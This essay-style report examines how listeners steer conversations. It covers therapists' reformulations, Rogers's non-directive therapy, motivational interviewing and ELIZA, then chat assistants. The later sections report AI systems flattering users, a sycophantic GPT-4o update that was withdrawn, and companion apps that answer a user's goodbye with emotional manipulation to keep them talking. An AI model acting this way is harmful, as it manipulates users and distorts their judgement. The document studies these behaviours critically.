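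In the third session, he told her that she felt "a kind of anger" towards her parents because she let them control her. She didn't object. In the fifth, she said she couldn't be very sympathetic with her mother, and he replied, "You don't feel sympathetic." This changed a remark about her behavior into one about her feelings. She agreed, and he went on, "You don't feel sorry for her you just feel angry."

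The client said she did feel sorry for her mother because she was ill, but that her mother didn't make the best of things and demanded too much of her father. The therapist said some of this was "duty stuff" about what she should feel, and asked what she did feel. After ten seconds, the client said, "Anger I think towards her."

By then, as Madill points out, the client would have needed a lot of skill to give any other answer. The therapist had supplied the word, treated her milder descriptions as a cover, and made finding her true feelings the task of the session. Still, she didn't simply adopt his account. He had traced her anger to being controlled, but she had just described how her mother treated her father, and she spoke of being angry at the kind of person her mother was.

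The therapy seems to have gone well. The client began with moderate to severe depression and ended with no depressive symptoms on the same questionnaire. One case can't show whether the talk about anger helped, and Madill doesn't try to establish whether the client had been angry all along. The therapist either helped her admit to a painful feeling she already had or talked her into believing she had it. The transcript would look much the same either way, so it is hard to judge a formulation by whether the client agrees with it.

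### Tidying an account for the record

Therapists also reshape what people say for more practical reasons, such as filling in a history or a list of problems. Antaki and colleagues looked for this in about nine hours of cognitive behavioural therapy from Britain's National Health Service and about the same amount of humanistic therapy from a private practice.

In one session, a client with trouble sleeping had received conflicting advice about her pills. A psychiatric nurse had told her not to take them after six o'clock because they were slightly stimulating, but her family doctor had said they weren't stimulating at all. The day before, she had taken one at two o'clock and one at seven. The therapist, who needed a list of problems to work through later, suggested that "one problem is no bedtime routine" and that they call another "sleep generally". The client said yes, and the therapist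 proposed writing down sleep as problem number two.

The list left out the conflicting advice, though a phone call to the doctor might have settled it. The therapist may have meant to return to it. Antaki and colleagues point out that a summary like this shows the client that someone has heard her, but records a version without details she may think important.

Formulations can also make things sound milder. One client described hearing a voice that was "very nasty" and menacing, and the therapist established that the voice didn't speak in long sentences. When the client said more about hitting someone and losing his temper, and mentioned writing some of it down, the therapist remarked that the client had been doing a lot of writing. Antaki and colleagues suggest that responding this way sets upsetting material aside until the therapist has taken the history.

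The same therapist's tact later caused a misunderstanding. She wanted to know whether the client was in hospital under the Mental Health Act, so she asked if he was saying that he had ended up there because he "hit this person" who took him to court. He had actually described kicking someone in the face. He answered that it was a different person, which was not what she wanted to know. At the end of the session she asked him outright.

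Clients correct formulations in other ways too. In a session Young describes, a therapist offered a woman an elaborate analogy for her difficulty with a man she couldn't look in the eye. She talked over the explanation to say she just couldn't stand too near him. The therapist could reinterpret her problem but didn't have the authority to contradict her about what she felt.

### Four types of formulation

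In a 2013 study that Knol and colleagues build on, Elina Weiste and Anssi Peräkylä compared formulations in 53 recorded sessions of psychoanalysis and cognitive therapy and distinguished four types. Suppose a client says, "My sister never calls unless she wants something."

| Type | What the therapist does | Invented example | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | Picks out something important in the client's own description | "So she only calls when she wants something." | Both therapies |
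| Rephrasing | Gives the therapist's version, with a focus on the client's experience | "So you feel used." | Both therapies |
| Relocating | Connects the experience to another time or place | "So it's how things were with your father." | Psychoanalysis only |
| Exaggerating | Overstates the client's point until it sounds implausible | "So she has never cared about you at all." | Cognitive therapy only |

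The last two types reflect each therapy's aims. Psychoanalysts look for patterns that run through a person's life, and cognitive therapists challenge beliefs they consider unrealistic.

An exaggerating formulation also favours a different reply from the other types. Kurhila and Radice note that it seems designed to get disagreement. The client here might protest, "Well, she did ring when I was ill," and so argue against her own complaint. In one recorded session, a client described a mother who wanted her children to be humble and rejected all criticism. The therapist overstated the mother's attitude until it sounded ridiculous, and the client disagreed, as intended. The method depends on the client noticing the exaggeration. A client who already nearly believed that her sister had never cared might just agree.

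### How often therapists keep the client's words

A therapist can also repeat a word or phrase unchanged, which Knol and colleagues call mirroring. In one of their recordings, a patient said she had begun to feel pity for the child she once was. After a long silence, the therapist said only "pity". By mirroring a word, the therapist asks the patient to say more about it, whereas a formulation tends to close the topic, because there is less left to discuss once both people have agreed on a summary.

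Knol and colleagues counted how often therapists reworded or mirrored what patients said in recordings from a Belgian trial of treatments for depression. They took four patients in cognitive behavioural therapy and four in psychodynamic therapy, which grew out of psychoanalysis. For each patient, they collected the first 25 times, from the sixth session on, that the therapist said back something the patient had said. The cognitive behavioural therapists reworded it 86% of the time and mirrored it 11% of the time. The psychodynamic therapists reworded it 61% of the time and mirrored it 34%. The rest fitted neither category.

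Knol and colleagues expected more mirroring from the psychodynamic therapists, whose manual recommends holding back on interpretation until they understand the patient well. These therapists did mirror more than the other therapists, but they still changed the patient's words most of the time. The habit of rewording may be hard to train away, or therapists may find it useful.

The exact percentages should be treated with some caution. Each patient supplied a quarter of the excerpts for one type of therapy, so one therapist who often said "so" could shift the result noticeably. The statistical test treated 200 excerpts as independent, although they came from only eight pairs of people. The count also covers only the moments when a therapist gave something back, and it doesn't measure which practice helped patients more.

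Rewording what a patient said doesn't always distort it, and the patient can correct the new version. One therapist in the trial suggested that a patient tended to cut himself off from other people. The patient said it was more that he distanced himself from the stupidity of some of them. The therapist accepted this and restated it as different from cutting himself off. The therapist's first version was wrong, but correcting it led them to a more precise description than either had started with.

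### One message, four formulations

The user's remark about her manager is seven words long: "My manager, mostly. The work is fine." The assistant could have said it back in any of these ways:

| Formulation | Words | Kept | Dropped | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So it's mostly your manager, and the work is fine." | 10 | The manager, "mostly", the work being fine | Nothing | Nothing |
| "So your manager is making you miserable." | 7 | The manager | "Mostly", the work being fine | A strong emotion |
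| "So you'd stay if you had a different manager." | 9 | The manager as the problem | "Mostly", the work being fine | A condition for staying |
| "So you find it hard to stand up to your manager." | 11 | The manager | "Mostly", the work being fine | A weakness in her |

She could answer "I suppose so" to all four, but the conversation would go in different directions. After the second, the assistant might ask how long she has felt like this. The third makes it easier to suggest changing teams, as the assistant did a few turns later. The fourth does in 11 words what Davis's therapist did to the housewife, and the assistant might follow it with tips on being assertive. But she had said nothing about how she behaves towards her manager, who might be impossible to stand up to.

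The rules for coding control don't separate these replies, so a coder has to compare each one with what the user wrote.

A length cap wouldn't distinguish them either, since all four are under 20 words. A tight cap might even make summaries less faithful. If a user writes 200 words about her job and the assistant has to summarize them in 20, it must leave out most of what she said and choose what to keep.

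A cap could also help by making the assistant stop sooner. A therapist usually offers a formulation and then waits, so the client can object before anything else happens. A chat assistant can write "It sounds like you find it hard to stand up to your manager" and then add five paragraphs of advice based on that. When the user finally gets to reply, she may respond to the advice without questioning the first sentence.

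### From the therapy room to chat

Therapists produced all of these formulations, so the recordings can't show how often an AI assistant changes what users say, or in which direction. The chatbot in the false-memory experiment confirmed details from its own questions, much as Madill's therapist cited his own suggestion as "what we've said", but the experiment didn't test summaries of what people had said themselves.

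Formulations might influence people more in chat than in therapy. Much of the evidence that clients were reluctant comes from their silences, such as the ten seconds before "Anger I think towards her." In an ordinary text chat, the model typically receives only the words, so it gets the same "yeah" whether the user typed it at once or after a minute. The therapists in these recordings could notice the silences, though they often pressed on anyway.

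If the model treats "I suppose so" as agreement, it may build on "you find it hard to stand up to your manager" ten messages later, when the user has forgotten that she never said it. Some chat programs also save short notes about a user for later conversations. A note that she "struggles with assertiveness" would affect advice on unrelated subjects. Unlike a client who hears a formulation, she might never get the chance to reject it.

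One clear advantage of chat is that the user's words stay on the screen, so she can scroll up and see that she wrote "mostly". The client with the sleeping problem had to rely on memory, and so did her therapist. But users have little reason to check a summary that sounds right, especially one that makes them feel understood.

Therapy clients have also asked for help seeing themselves differently, and they usually know a therapist will offer interpretations. Someone who asks an assistant about a difficult manager may want only practical advice. The same 11-word formulation could be reasonable for a therapist to try but come across as an unwelcome diagnosis from an assistant.

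Researchers could test for this by asking people to describe a problem at work to an assistant that randomly either keeps their wording or recasts the problem as a weakness of theirs. Each person would then describe the problem again to someone who hadn't seen the chat. If the people whose problem was recast blamed themselves more often than the others, and used the assistant's words to do it, the effect of the formulation would have lasted beyond the conversation. The researchers could also record how many people objected during the chat, since both Davis's client and Madill's objected at first and agreed later.

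## Whether an assistant that only follows can avoid leading

An assistant that stuck to the user's own words would repeat what she wrote and leave the direction to her. It could not tell her that she finds it hard to stand up to her manager unless she had said so. The American psychologist Carl Rogers built a school of therapy on a similar idea in the 1940s, and therapists still argue about whether anyone, including Rogers, could follow a client without leading.

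### Rogers's case

In *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy*, Rogers (1946) argued that people have a strong drive to grow and will work out their own problems if someone gives them a safe place to do it. The therapist tries to see the client's situation as the client sees it, and shows this mostly by reflecting the feelings the client has expressed. The therapist doesn't question, probe, blame, interpret, advise, suggest, persuade or reassure, which rules out most of what chat assistants write.

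Rogers had practical reasons as well as moral ones. He thought clients know which subjects they are ready to explore, stop before a subject becomes too painful, and reach more accurate insights than a therapist could give them. He complained that other therapists only claimed to trust their clients, and compared them to a mother who believes her teenager can run his own life, as long as he takes the directions she approves of.

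He also denied that his method was "a subtle way of guiding the client", but admitted that some of his early published cases contained traces of such guidance.

Rogers's denial that the therapist leads is harder to accept because he also claimed, with pride, that this therapy was predictable. Clients first let out their feelings, then gained insight, then took small steps towards new goals, and after a first interview he felt sure what the later ones would look like. If the therapist does not lead, it is odd that so many clients go the same way. Rogers explained this by saying that the same growth forces exist in nearly everyone. A sceptic could answer that the therapist was encouraging some kinds of talk more than others without noticing.

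### Truax's study of Rogers

By the 1950s psychologists knew that small signs of approval could change what people say. In a 1955 experiment, Joel Greenspoon asked students to say any words that came to mind and murmured "mmm-hmm" after every plural noun. The students produced more plural nouns. *Verbal Reinforcement of Client Dependency in the Initial Stage of Psychotherapy* (Caracena, 1963) reports a similar result from 72 recorded interviews. Clients made more remarks expressing dependence when the therapist took such remarks up.

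Charles Truax, a former colleague of Rogers, looked for the same effect in Rogers's own work. In a 1966 paper, *Reinforcement and Nonreinforcement in Rogerian Psychotherapy*, he analysed recordings of one long, successful therapy. He took 40 short excerpts, each with a remark by the client between two by Rogers. Clinical psychologists rated the client's talk on nine scales, including insight and anxiety. Rogers's replies were rated for empathy, warmth and directiveness.

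Ratings of Rogers's empathy, warmth and directiveness depended on what the client had just said for five of the nine kinds of talk, which suggests he did not accept everything equally. He was more empathic or warmer, or less directive, when the client showed insight, for example, drew distinctions between feelings, or talked in a style like his own. Over the course of the therapy, four of those five kinds of talk changed in the direction he had favoured. Of the four kinds he hadn't responded to selectively, only one changed.

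The first finding is stronger than the second. If five of the nine kinds of talk had changed for unrelated reasons, at least four of them would have been among the five that Rogers favoured about one time in six. Truax also studied only one client, and she could have influenced her therapist. A client who speaks clearly about her feelings is easier to understand, so her therapist may sound more empathic because she is improving.

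*Development of the therapeutic language coding system (SICOLENTE)* (2018) compared filmed sessions by Rogers, the cognitive therapist Albert Ellis and the Gestalt therapist Fritz Perls. Rogers gave more support than either of the others and introduced less new information than Perls. So Rogers could have added little to what clients said and still influenced which parts of it they continued to discuss.

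### What person-centred therapists reply

Person-centred therapists, who follow Rogers, mostly accept that they influence clients. The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy's article *what it really means to be non directive* quotes Moon and Rice, who say that any two people in a relationship influence each other. In their view, a non-directive therapist does not use that influence to serve an agenda for the client. The therapist leaves the client's goals to the client and has goals only for herself, such as listening well.

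By that standard, Truax's results needn't count against Rogers, because he could have responded more warmly when a client showed insight without intending to produce more of it. But this defence depends on what the therapist intends. A user can't examine a language model's intentions, and its developer may well have an agenda, such as keeping the user on the app.

Other critics think the aim itself is impossible. Kahn (1999), in *A critique of nondirectivity in the person-centered approach*, argues that therapists can't be consistently non-directive because they can't shed their personal and theoretical biases. Eelen, Depreeuw and Van Den Bergh (2018), who are behaviour therapists, go further in *The Therapist as Conditioned Stimulus*, a translation of a 1989 chapter. They say that anyone who can finish the sentence "I'm doing this to..." is a manipulator, including the client-centred therapists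 who deny it. That definition covers every purposeful act, including a doctor's explanation of a drug. Their better point is that no therapist warns a client beforehand that the reflections are meant to take her deeper into her feelings. They suspect that the method depends partly on the client not thinking about it.

Even a therapist who was equally warm about everything would have some effect on the client. In *How nondirective therapy directs*, Frankel, Rachlin and Yip-Bannicq (2012) point out that the therapist accepts the client unconditionally, while the client often doesn't accept herself that way. If a client thinks she has worth only when she is working, a therapist who accepts her just as fully when she describes a day in bed is gently contradicting her. Frankel and colleagues think such conflicts are how the therapy helps.

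Some person-centred therapists worry about colleagues who follow clients in order to lead them. ADPCA (2026), the journal of an association devoted to Rogers's approach, objects to therapists who use his methods to gain a client's trust and then "guide, educate, or coach" them. A company could easily build an assistant that did the same to its users.

### "Mm-hm" as a way of leading

Conversation analysts have examined what non-directive practice sounds like turn by turn. *On active listening in person-centered, solution-focused psychotherapy* (Fitzgerald and Leudar, 2010) examines one therapist's continuers, the "mm-hm" and similar sounds she made while listening, across 50 sessions with seven clients.

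She used three kinds. The first were the ordinary ones anybody uses while listening to a story. The second were sympathetic and came when clients described their troubles. The third, which the researchers call channelling, followed remarks in which clients said something positive about themselves or took a step towards a solution. These were often louder than the surrounding talk and came with almost no pause. None of the three added any content, but the third nudged clients towards solutions.

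The therapist was Pamela Fitzgerald herself, who was doing a doctorate with the psychologist Ivan Leudar. In *On how to include psychotherapists in research on psychotherapies*, Leudar reports that she thought the analysis exposed a contradiction in her approach, which is supposed to be non-directive but also directs in subtle ways. Her practice combined Rogers's methods with solution-focused therapy, which deliberately looks for clients' strengths, so a stricter follower of Rogers might have nudged clients less.

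She and Leudar also disagreed about how she handled some clients' complaints about conditions at work, which she didn't encourage. Leudar, a lifelong trade unionist who had represented colleagues in disputes, thought the complaints were justified and would have tried to get the conditions changed. The clients had raised the subject of work themselves, and nobody told them to stop complaining, but she gave a more enthusiastic "mm-hm" when they talked about coping.

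In a later paper, *On the use of formulations in person-centered, solution-focused short-term psychotherapy*, Fitzgerald and Leudar (2012) ask what counts as non-directive in practice. They show the therapist using formulations to guide clients towards lines of thought that help them change. A therapist can therefore avoid every turn Rogers forbade and still lead with the two kinds he allowed, encouraging murmurs and reflections.

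### Following in order to lead

Motivational interviewing does this openly. The psychologist William Miller developed it in the early 1980s for people with drinking problems, and it has since spread to work on smoking, diet and diabetes, and to veterinary practice.

Suppose someone says, "I ought to cut down, but a drink helps me unwind." Counsellors call the first half change talk and the second half sustain talk. "You think you ought to cut down" and "It helps you unwind" are equally accurate reflections. A counsellor following Rogers would try to reflect whichever seemed to matter more to the client. A motivational interviewer listens to both but tries to draw out and strengthen the change talk. Miller and Rose, in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (2009), describe the original method as responding differently depending on what clients say, within a generally empathic style.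 *From Persuasion to Partnership* (2026), a review written for vets, also says that reflective listening can "selectively reinforce change talk".

The theory is that people persuade themselves when they hear themselves argue for change, but defend what they do now when a counsellor argues for it. Drawing out someone's views isn't always the most persuasive approach. Hackenburg's team found that AI models arguing about politics were less persuasive when told to do this than when simply told to persuade. But those participants had no particular reason to want to change their minds, whereas many people with a drinking problem already half want to stop.

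In an early experiment that Miller and Rose describe, researchers randomly assigned problem drinkers to hear the results of a check-up in one of two styles. In one, counsellors tried to persuade them and confronted any resistance. In the other, the same counsellors listened reflectively and drew out the drinkers' own concerns. The second group produced about twice as much change talk and half as much resistance. This is good evidence that a counsellor's style affects what clients say. But the experiment compared reflective listening only with confrontation, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the counsellors' choice of which half of a client's sentence to reflect.

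Researchers have looked at that choice more directly by coding each turn and the one after it. Dobber, Latour and colleagues (2020), in *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence*, coded 66 sessions with 14 patients who had schizophrenia or a related disorder and had relapsed after stopping their medication. The therapists wanted them to keep taking it. This is how often each kind of remark by a therapist led straight into each kind of remark by the patient:

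| Therapist's remark | Patient then favours medication | Patient then opposes it | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects the case for medication | 74% | 2% | 24% |
| Reflects the case against | 5% | 67% | 29% |
| Reflects both sides | 29% | 24% | 47% |
| Reflects something neutral | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| Asks about the case for | 69% | 4% | 27% |
| Asks about the case against | 8% | 58% | 35% |

When the therapist picked up one side, patients continued with it 58% to 74% of the time. Reflections worked slightly better than questions, whichever side the therapist picked up. Praising patients or stressing that the decision was theirs, which the method also recommends, led to change talk only 6% of the time.

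These percentages exaggerate the therapists' influence, though. A therapist can reflect the case for medication only if the patient has just made it, or come close, and a patient who has just made it may well continue without the reflection. To isolate the reflection's effect, researchers would need to take remarks that contained both sides and choose at random which side the therapist reflected.

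The therapists were also beginners, and some of the change talk was hardly the patient's own. One therapist asked a patient why his doctor thought medication was important. The patient said it was "just for my illness", and the therapist answered, "So it does help you."

Other sequence studies have had similar results. *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* (2014) describes 97 emergency department sessions in which only the turns that motivational interviewing recommends made change talk significantly more likely to come next. The links seem weaker in ordinary therapy. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* (2026) examined 1,573 sessions and found small but consistent associations between a therapist's empathy and how much the client disclosed in the next turn.

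### From what people say to what they do

*A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) combined 36 studies, most of them about alcohol or drugs, with 3,025 participants in total. When counsellors used more of the recommended skills, their clients produced more change talk (a correlation of 0.55) but also more sustain talk (0.40). Both correlations are based on raw counts, so some of each is probably due to longer sessions containing more of everything.

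Using proportions avoids that problem, but the correlations are then weaker. The share of a counsellor's turns that followed the method correlated at 0.11 with the share of the client's talk that favoured change. The client's share correlated at 0.16 with less drinking, drug use or other risky behaviour later on. Squaring these correlations shows that one measure accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other in the first case, and under 3% in the second.

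The amount of change talk did not significantly predict what people did. More sustain talk significantly predicted worse outcomes (0.19), perhaps only because people who argue against stopping are less ready to stop. Researchers have also looked at particular kinds of change talk, such as commitment talk. In one trial that Miller and Rose discuss, people whose commitments grew stronger during the session were more likely to stay off drugs. But a study of 54 sessions with homeless adolescents found no link between commitment talk and later drug or alcohol use.

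A large number of trials have found that motivational interviewing helps many people, so these weak links mostly mean that nobody knows quite how it works. They are also a reason not to judge an assistant's influence from transcripts alone. An assistant could get a user to say "I really should resign" five times in an evening without making her any more likely to resign.

### ELIZA

ELIZA, the first famous chatbot, did little except reflect users' statements back to them and ask questions. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described it in 1966, the same year Truax's paper appeared. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a therapist in Rogers's style, though Rogers would have objected to how many questions it asked.

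ELIZA searched each message for keywords and chose the highest-ranked one. It matched the message to a pattern, changed "my" to "your" and "I" to "you", and put the pieces into a stock reply. When a woman typed "my boyfriend made me come here", ELIZA replied "your boyfriend made you come here". If it found no keyword, it replied with something like "Please go on" or returned to an earlier remark that had contained "my".

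In Weizenbaum's published sample, the woman later mentions her father, and ELIZA asks what else comes to mind when she thinks of him. She types "Bullies." ELIZA has no keyword for that, so it brings back the stored remark and asks whether this has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. The program had no information about bullies, fathers or boyfriends beyond the words themselves, so she had to make any connection herself, even though the question reads like a sharp observation about the men in her life.

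Weizenbaum understood why this worked. If someone tells a psychiatrist about a long boat ride and he answers, "Tell me about boats," they assume he has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users imagined that it had reasons too, and that it understood and sympathized with them. Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

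Even so, ELIZA selected which of the user's own subjects to respond to, using ranks that Weizenbaum had assigned to keywords in the script. He gave "computer" the highest rank, so if a user wrote that she had been lonely since her mother died and spent all day at her computer, ELIZA would probably ask whether computers worried her.

Developers have since combined the two traditions. *A Motivational Interviewing Chatbot With Generative Reflections* (2023) describes a program for smokers in which a language model writes the reflections. The paper distinguishes simple reflections, which restate what the smoker said, from complex ones, which contain a guess about something the smoker hasn't said.

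### When an assistant agrees too much

ELIZA did little more than mirror what people said. Today's assistants are more likely to agree and then add reasons. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with users or flatters them at the expense of accuracy, and they usually trace this to training on people's ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after finding that it validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger.

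An assistant that agrees with a user follows the direction she has set, but it can still change what she thinks. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly.

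An assistant's tendency to agree with the user can build up over a long conversation. In *Truth Decay* (2025), Joshua Liu and colleagues found that models lost accuracy over several turns as simulated users kept pushing wrong answers. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Shomik Jain and colleagues tested models with two weeks of real users' conversations. This history often made the models more agreeable, especially when it was stored as a user profile.

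In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with nobody to interrupt them. Conversations that began with the same opening statement diverged, and each model tended towards its own characteristic way of talking. This also happened when the researchers gave neither copy a side to argue, so responding to a partner was enough to produce a direction.

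The drift may be less distinct than it sounds. Ko and Geiping score how separate each model's final messages are from those of its nearest neighbour and treat any score above 1 as separation. Written out, with D for the distance between the centres of the two groups and W for the scatter within each, their score is

score = 1 + (D² + W of the neighbour) / W of the model

so it can't fall below 1. Four of the eight models scored under 2, which means that the neighbour's centre was closer than the typical scatter within the model's own group.

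A clearer, more dramatic case comes from Anthropic. When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, more than nine in ten conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and ended in something close to wordless symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy repeatedly matched the other's positive tone and made it slightly stronger. A person would probably have got bored or changed the subject, so these conversations don't show what happens to users. But a user who is angry or frightened may not change the subject, and an assistant that reflects each message a little more strongly could then have a similar effect.

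### Who sets the topic and who selects what to develop

A user can set the topic of every exchange while the assistant chooses which part of it they discuss further. The woman who is thinking about leaving her job wrote, "My manager, mostly. The work is fine." An assistant that could only repeat her words might answer "Your manager", and she would probably describe him. If it answered "The work is fine" instead, she might talk about reasons to stay. If it answered "Mostly?", she might say what else is wrong. Each reply is faithful to what she wrote and stays on her topic.

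A coder would have to list everything the user raised and mark which parts the assistant took up to record the difference. Truax made a similar comparison between what Rogers's client said and how warmly Rogers replied.

An assistant can be less selective about what it responds to. After therapists in the Dutch study reflected both sides, patients were almost as likely to speak against medication as for it. An assistant could also reflect both sides by writing "Mostly your manager, and the work is fine", at least when the user's message is that short. Or it could write "Okay" and let her choose what to discuss next, as it did once in the worked conversation.

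## How the end of a turn sets up the next one

An assistant that replies "Okay" leaves the user to decide what comes next. One that ends with "Would you like me to draft a note asking about openings?" makes a yes or a no the expected reply. The offer has this effect because it is the first half of an adjacency pair and it ends the turn.

*Opening up Closings* (Schegloff and Sacks, 1973) states the basic rule for such pairs. A speaker who produces a recognisable first part should stop as soon as it could be complete and let the other person respond. Questions and offers therefore tend to come at the end of a spoken turn. This position matters because each new turn can take the conversation in another direction, so a reply that isn't given in the next turn may not be given at all.

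A chat assistant can break this rule by asking a question in its second paragraph and then writing four more. Some users of Google's health assistant overlooked questions placed this way. A question in the last line is harder to miss because it's the last thing the user reads before replying.

### Why people can't just stop talking

Schegloff and Sacks noticed that the rules of turn-taking don't include a way to end a conversation, so in principle the talk could go on forever. If one person simply stops, the other may take the silence for anger or rudeness. To end the conversation, both people have to reach a point where one can finish speaking and the other can stay silent without seeming to withhold a reply.

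An exchange of goodbyes partly solves this. Both goodbyes are needed because the second shows that the other person has understood and agrees to stop. Someone who says "goodbye" and hangs up before the reply ends the call without waiting for that agreement.

Goodbyes also need some preparation. People often hold back a piece of news until it fits what someone else has just said, and that moment may never arrive. So before the goodbyes, one person usually passes up a turn with just "O.K." or "We-ell". If Ruth does this on the phone, Tom can answer "Okay", and they can say goodbye. Or he can ask, "Did you ever get the brakes fixed?" Ruth then has to talk about the brakes before she can politely leave, and that may remind her of something else. In one conversation with an 85-page transcript, the first possible move towards closing came on page 20. Schegloff and Sacks consider it a strength of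 the arrangement that people get a last chance to bring things up.

Other remarks can do the same job as "O.K." *Closing Up Closings* (2002) gives the example of a proverbial summary, such as "Things always work out for the best", which the other person can accept or decline as a way of ending.

Chat removes much of this difficulty, because a user can close the window without leaving another person waiting. Most users seem to leave without saying goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched real conversations for 60 common ways of saying goodbye and found one in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 12% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness app. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations and appeared in over half of the longest. But the search covered every message, so longer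 conversations also had more chances to produce a match.

Even when a user signals that she is finished, the assistant gets another turn. If she types "Thanks, that's all," it can reply "You're welcome", which accepts the closing. It can also ask whether she'd like a checklist for her last week at work, which reopens the conversation on a topic she didn't choose. "Is there anything else?" falls between these. It gives her a free turn, much as Ruth's "Okay" gives one to Tom, though the wording may favour a no.

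### Three hundred people's ChatGPT histories

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how often ordinary users take up an assistant's suggestions. The researchers recruited 300 people in the United States and four European countries, who used the right of access in European data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT histories and donated them. Participants needed at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, so they were fairly committed users. Most of the conversations took place before anyone asked for them, so people had little reason to behave differently for the researchers.

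The donated histories contain 138,000 conversations and about 825,000 turns, counting a message and its reply as one turn. The analysis covers the about 756,000 turns from January 2023 to October 2025.

Karnam and colleagues define steering as a follow-up question or a request for more information at the end of the assistant's message. Under this definition, an assistant that ends a recipe with "Shall I make a shopping list?" is steering. They used GPT-4o to assign one of three labels to each assistant message paired with the user's next message.

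| What happens | Label | Share of turns |
|---|---|---|
| The user says yes | Successful steering | 18.3% |
| The user asks about something else | Failed attempt | 24.6% |
| The assistant had ended without a question or offer | No attempt | 57.1% |

The assistant tried to set up the next turn about 43% of the time, and users went along with a little under half of those attempts.

To check the labels, two of the researchers coded 262 turns by hand, and a third settled their disagreements. GPT-4o matched the result 75% of the time. Karnam and colleagues suggest that people found the labelling almost as hard as the model did, because agreement between the two human coders was similar, at 83%. But that figure is a kappa, which allows for chance, while the 75% is a plain percentage. If the three labels were as common in the sample as in the whole dataset, the kappa can be converted:

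chance agreement = 0.183² + 0.246² + 0.571² = 0.42

actual agreement = 0.42 + 0.834 × (1 − 0.42) = 0.90

By that estimate, the human coders disagreed on one turn in ten, and GPT-4o mislabelled one in four. Errors on that scale could explain the gap between 18.3% and 24.6%.

The most striking result is a change over time. Before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, about 11% of conversations contained at least one suggestion that the user took up. Afterwards the share rose to almost 50%. (The graph behind these figures plots turns, but conversations is the likelier reading, since users took up a suggestion in only 18.3% of turns overall.)

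Some of the rise may come from longer conversations. If users take up a suggestion in one reply out of ten, 19% of conversations with two replies will include at least one such reply, compared with 47% of conversations with six. The share of conversations that include one can therefore more than double even if the assistant and its users behave as before. But longer conversations can't be the whole explanation, because the share of turns in which the assistant made no suggestion also fell after the new model arrived.

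### What the steering label counts

The definition covers useful questions as well as intrusive ones. For example, Google's health assistant asked a user about a recent blood test, and the user replied with a platelet count. This would count as successful steering, even though the question helped the assistant answer what the user had asked.

It also leaves out anything earlier in the message. In the worked conversation about leaving a job, the question in the assistant's first message, "What is it about the job?", would count as successful steering because the user answered it. The remark in its fourth message that most people try changing teams would not count, because that message doesn't end with a question or offer. Yet the remark gave her the new idea, so someone who relied on these labels would miss that the assistant had steered her there.

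Karnam and colleagues also found that conversations with successful steering were longer. They suggest that steering encourages deeper exchanges, and it might, but the evidence is a correlation. A longer conversation has more chances to include a suggestion that someone takes up, and a person with a lot to discuss may be readier to say yes. In their data, users disclosed personal information in about 60% of conversations with successful steering, compared with about 40% of those where they didn't take up the suggestions. Some of that difference must come from the definition of success, because an assistant that asks for personal details and gets them has steered successfully.

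The labels also leave out one common form of refusal, ending the conversation, because GPT-4o could label a suggestion only if the user wrote something afterwards. If the assistant offers a shopping list and the user closes the window, the figures don't include that offer. The dataset has nearly 135,000 conversations and 756,000 turns, so more than one assistant message in six was the last in its conversation. The 24.6% figure therefore probably understates how often users ignored offers.

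How often users took up ChatGPT's suggestions varied with its role in the conversation, which GPT-4o classified as assistant, adviser or companion. Users took up at least one suggestion in 42.3% of companion conversations, 34.4% of assistant conversations and 25.3% of adviser conversations. In more than half of the adviser conversations, they ignored every suggestion. The woman with the difficult manager would probably count as asking for advice, so on these figures she is more likely than not to ignore the offer of a note. Some of the difference may come from the suggestions themselves, since it is easier to answer "How did that feel?" than to accept an offer of a spreadsheet.

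### Companions that always ask another question

Companion apps offer friendship or romance with an AI character, and many earn more when people stay longer. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who were between 18 and 25 when they began romantic relationships with AI companions. Some used dedicated apps such as Replika, and others used general assistants such as ChatGPT. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats.

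Participants described AI companions that ended every message with a follow-up question. One said of hers, "Every time I said something, she had something else to ask me." Another told his companion that he felt low, and after they talked it over, he said her words had helped. The conversation might have ended there, but the companion asked him to say more about how he felt now, and whether it was warmth or just relief. When a third participant left for school, his companion sent him off warmly but added that it wanted to hear that night how the day had gone, which gave him a reason to start another conversation.

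Chen and Hiniker point out that people in loving relationships don't end every turn with a question. But a partner can also show interest by waiting, and a chat companion that sends only one message per turn can't wait and then ask. In principle, it could still say "I'm glad" without adding a question.

These interviews show that some users notice the questions and feel pressed by them, but not how common the habit is. Chen and Hiniker recruited partly by approaching people who had posted about their companions online, and participants chose which chats to share.

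### When the user says goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 short conversations, 200 on each of six apps. After four exchanges, the user said something like "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers then judged whether the app's reply used emotional manipulation to prolong the conversation.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
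|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

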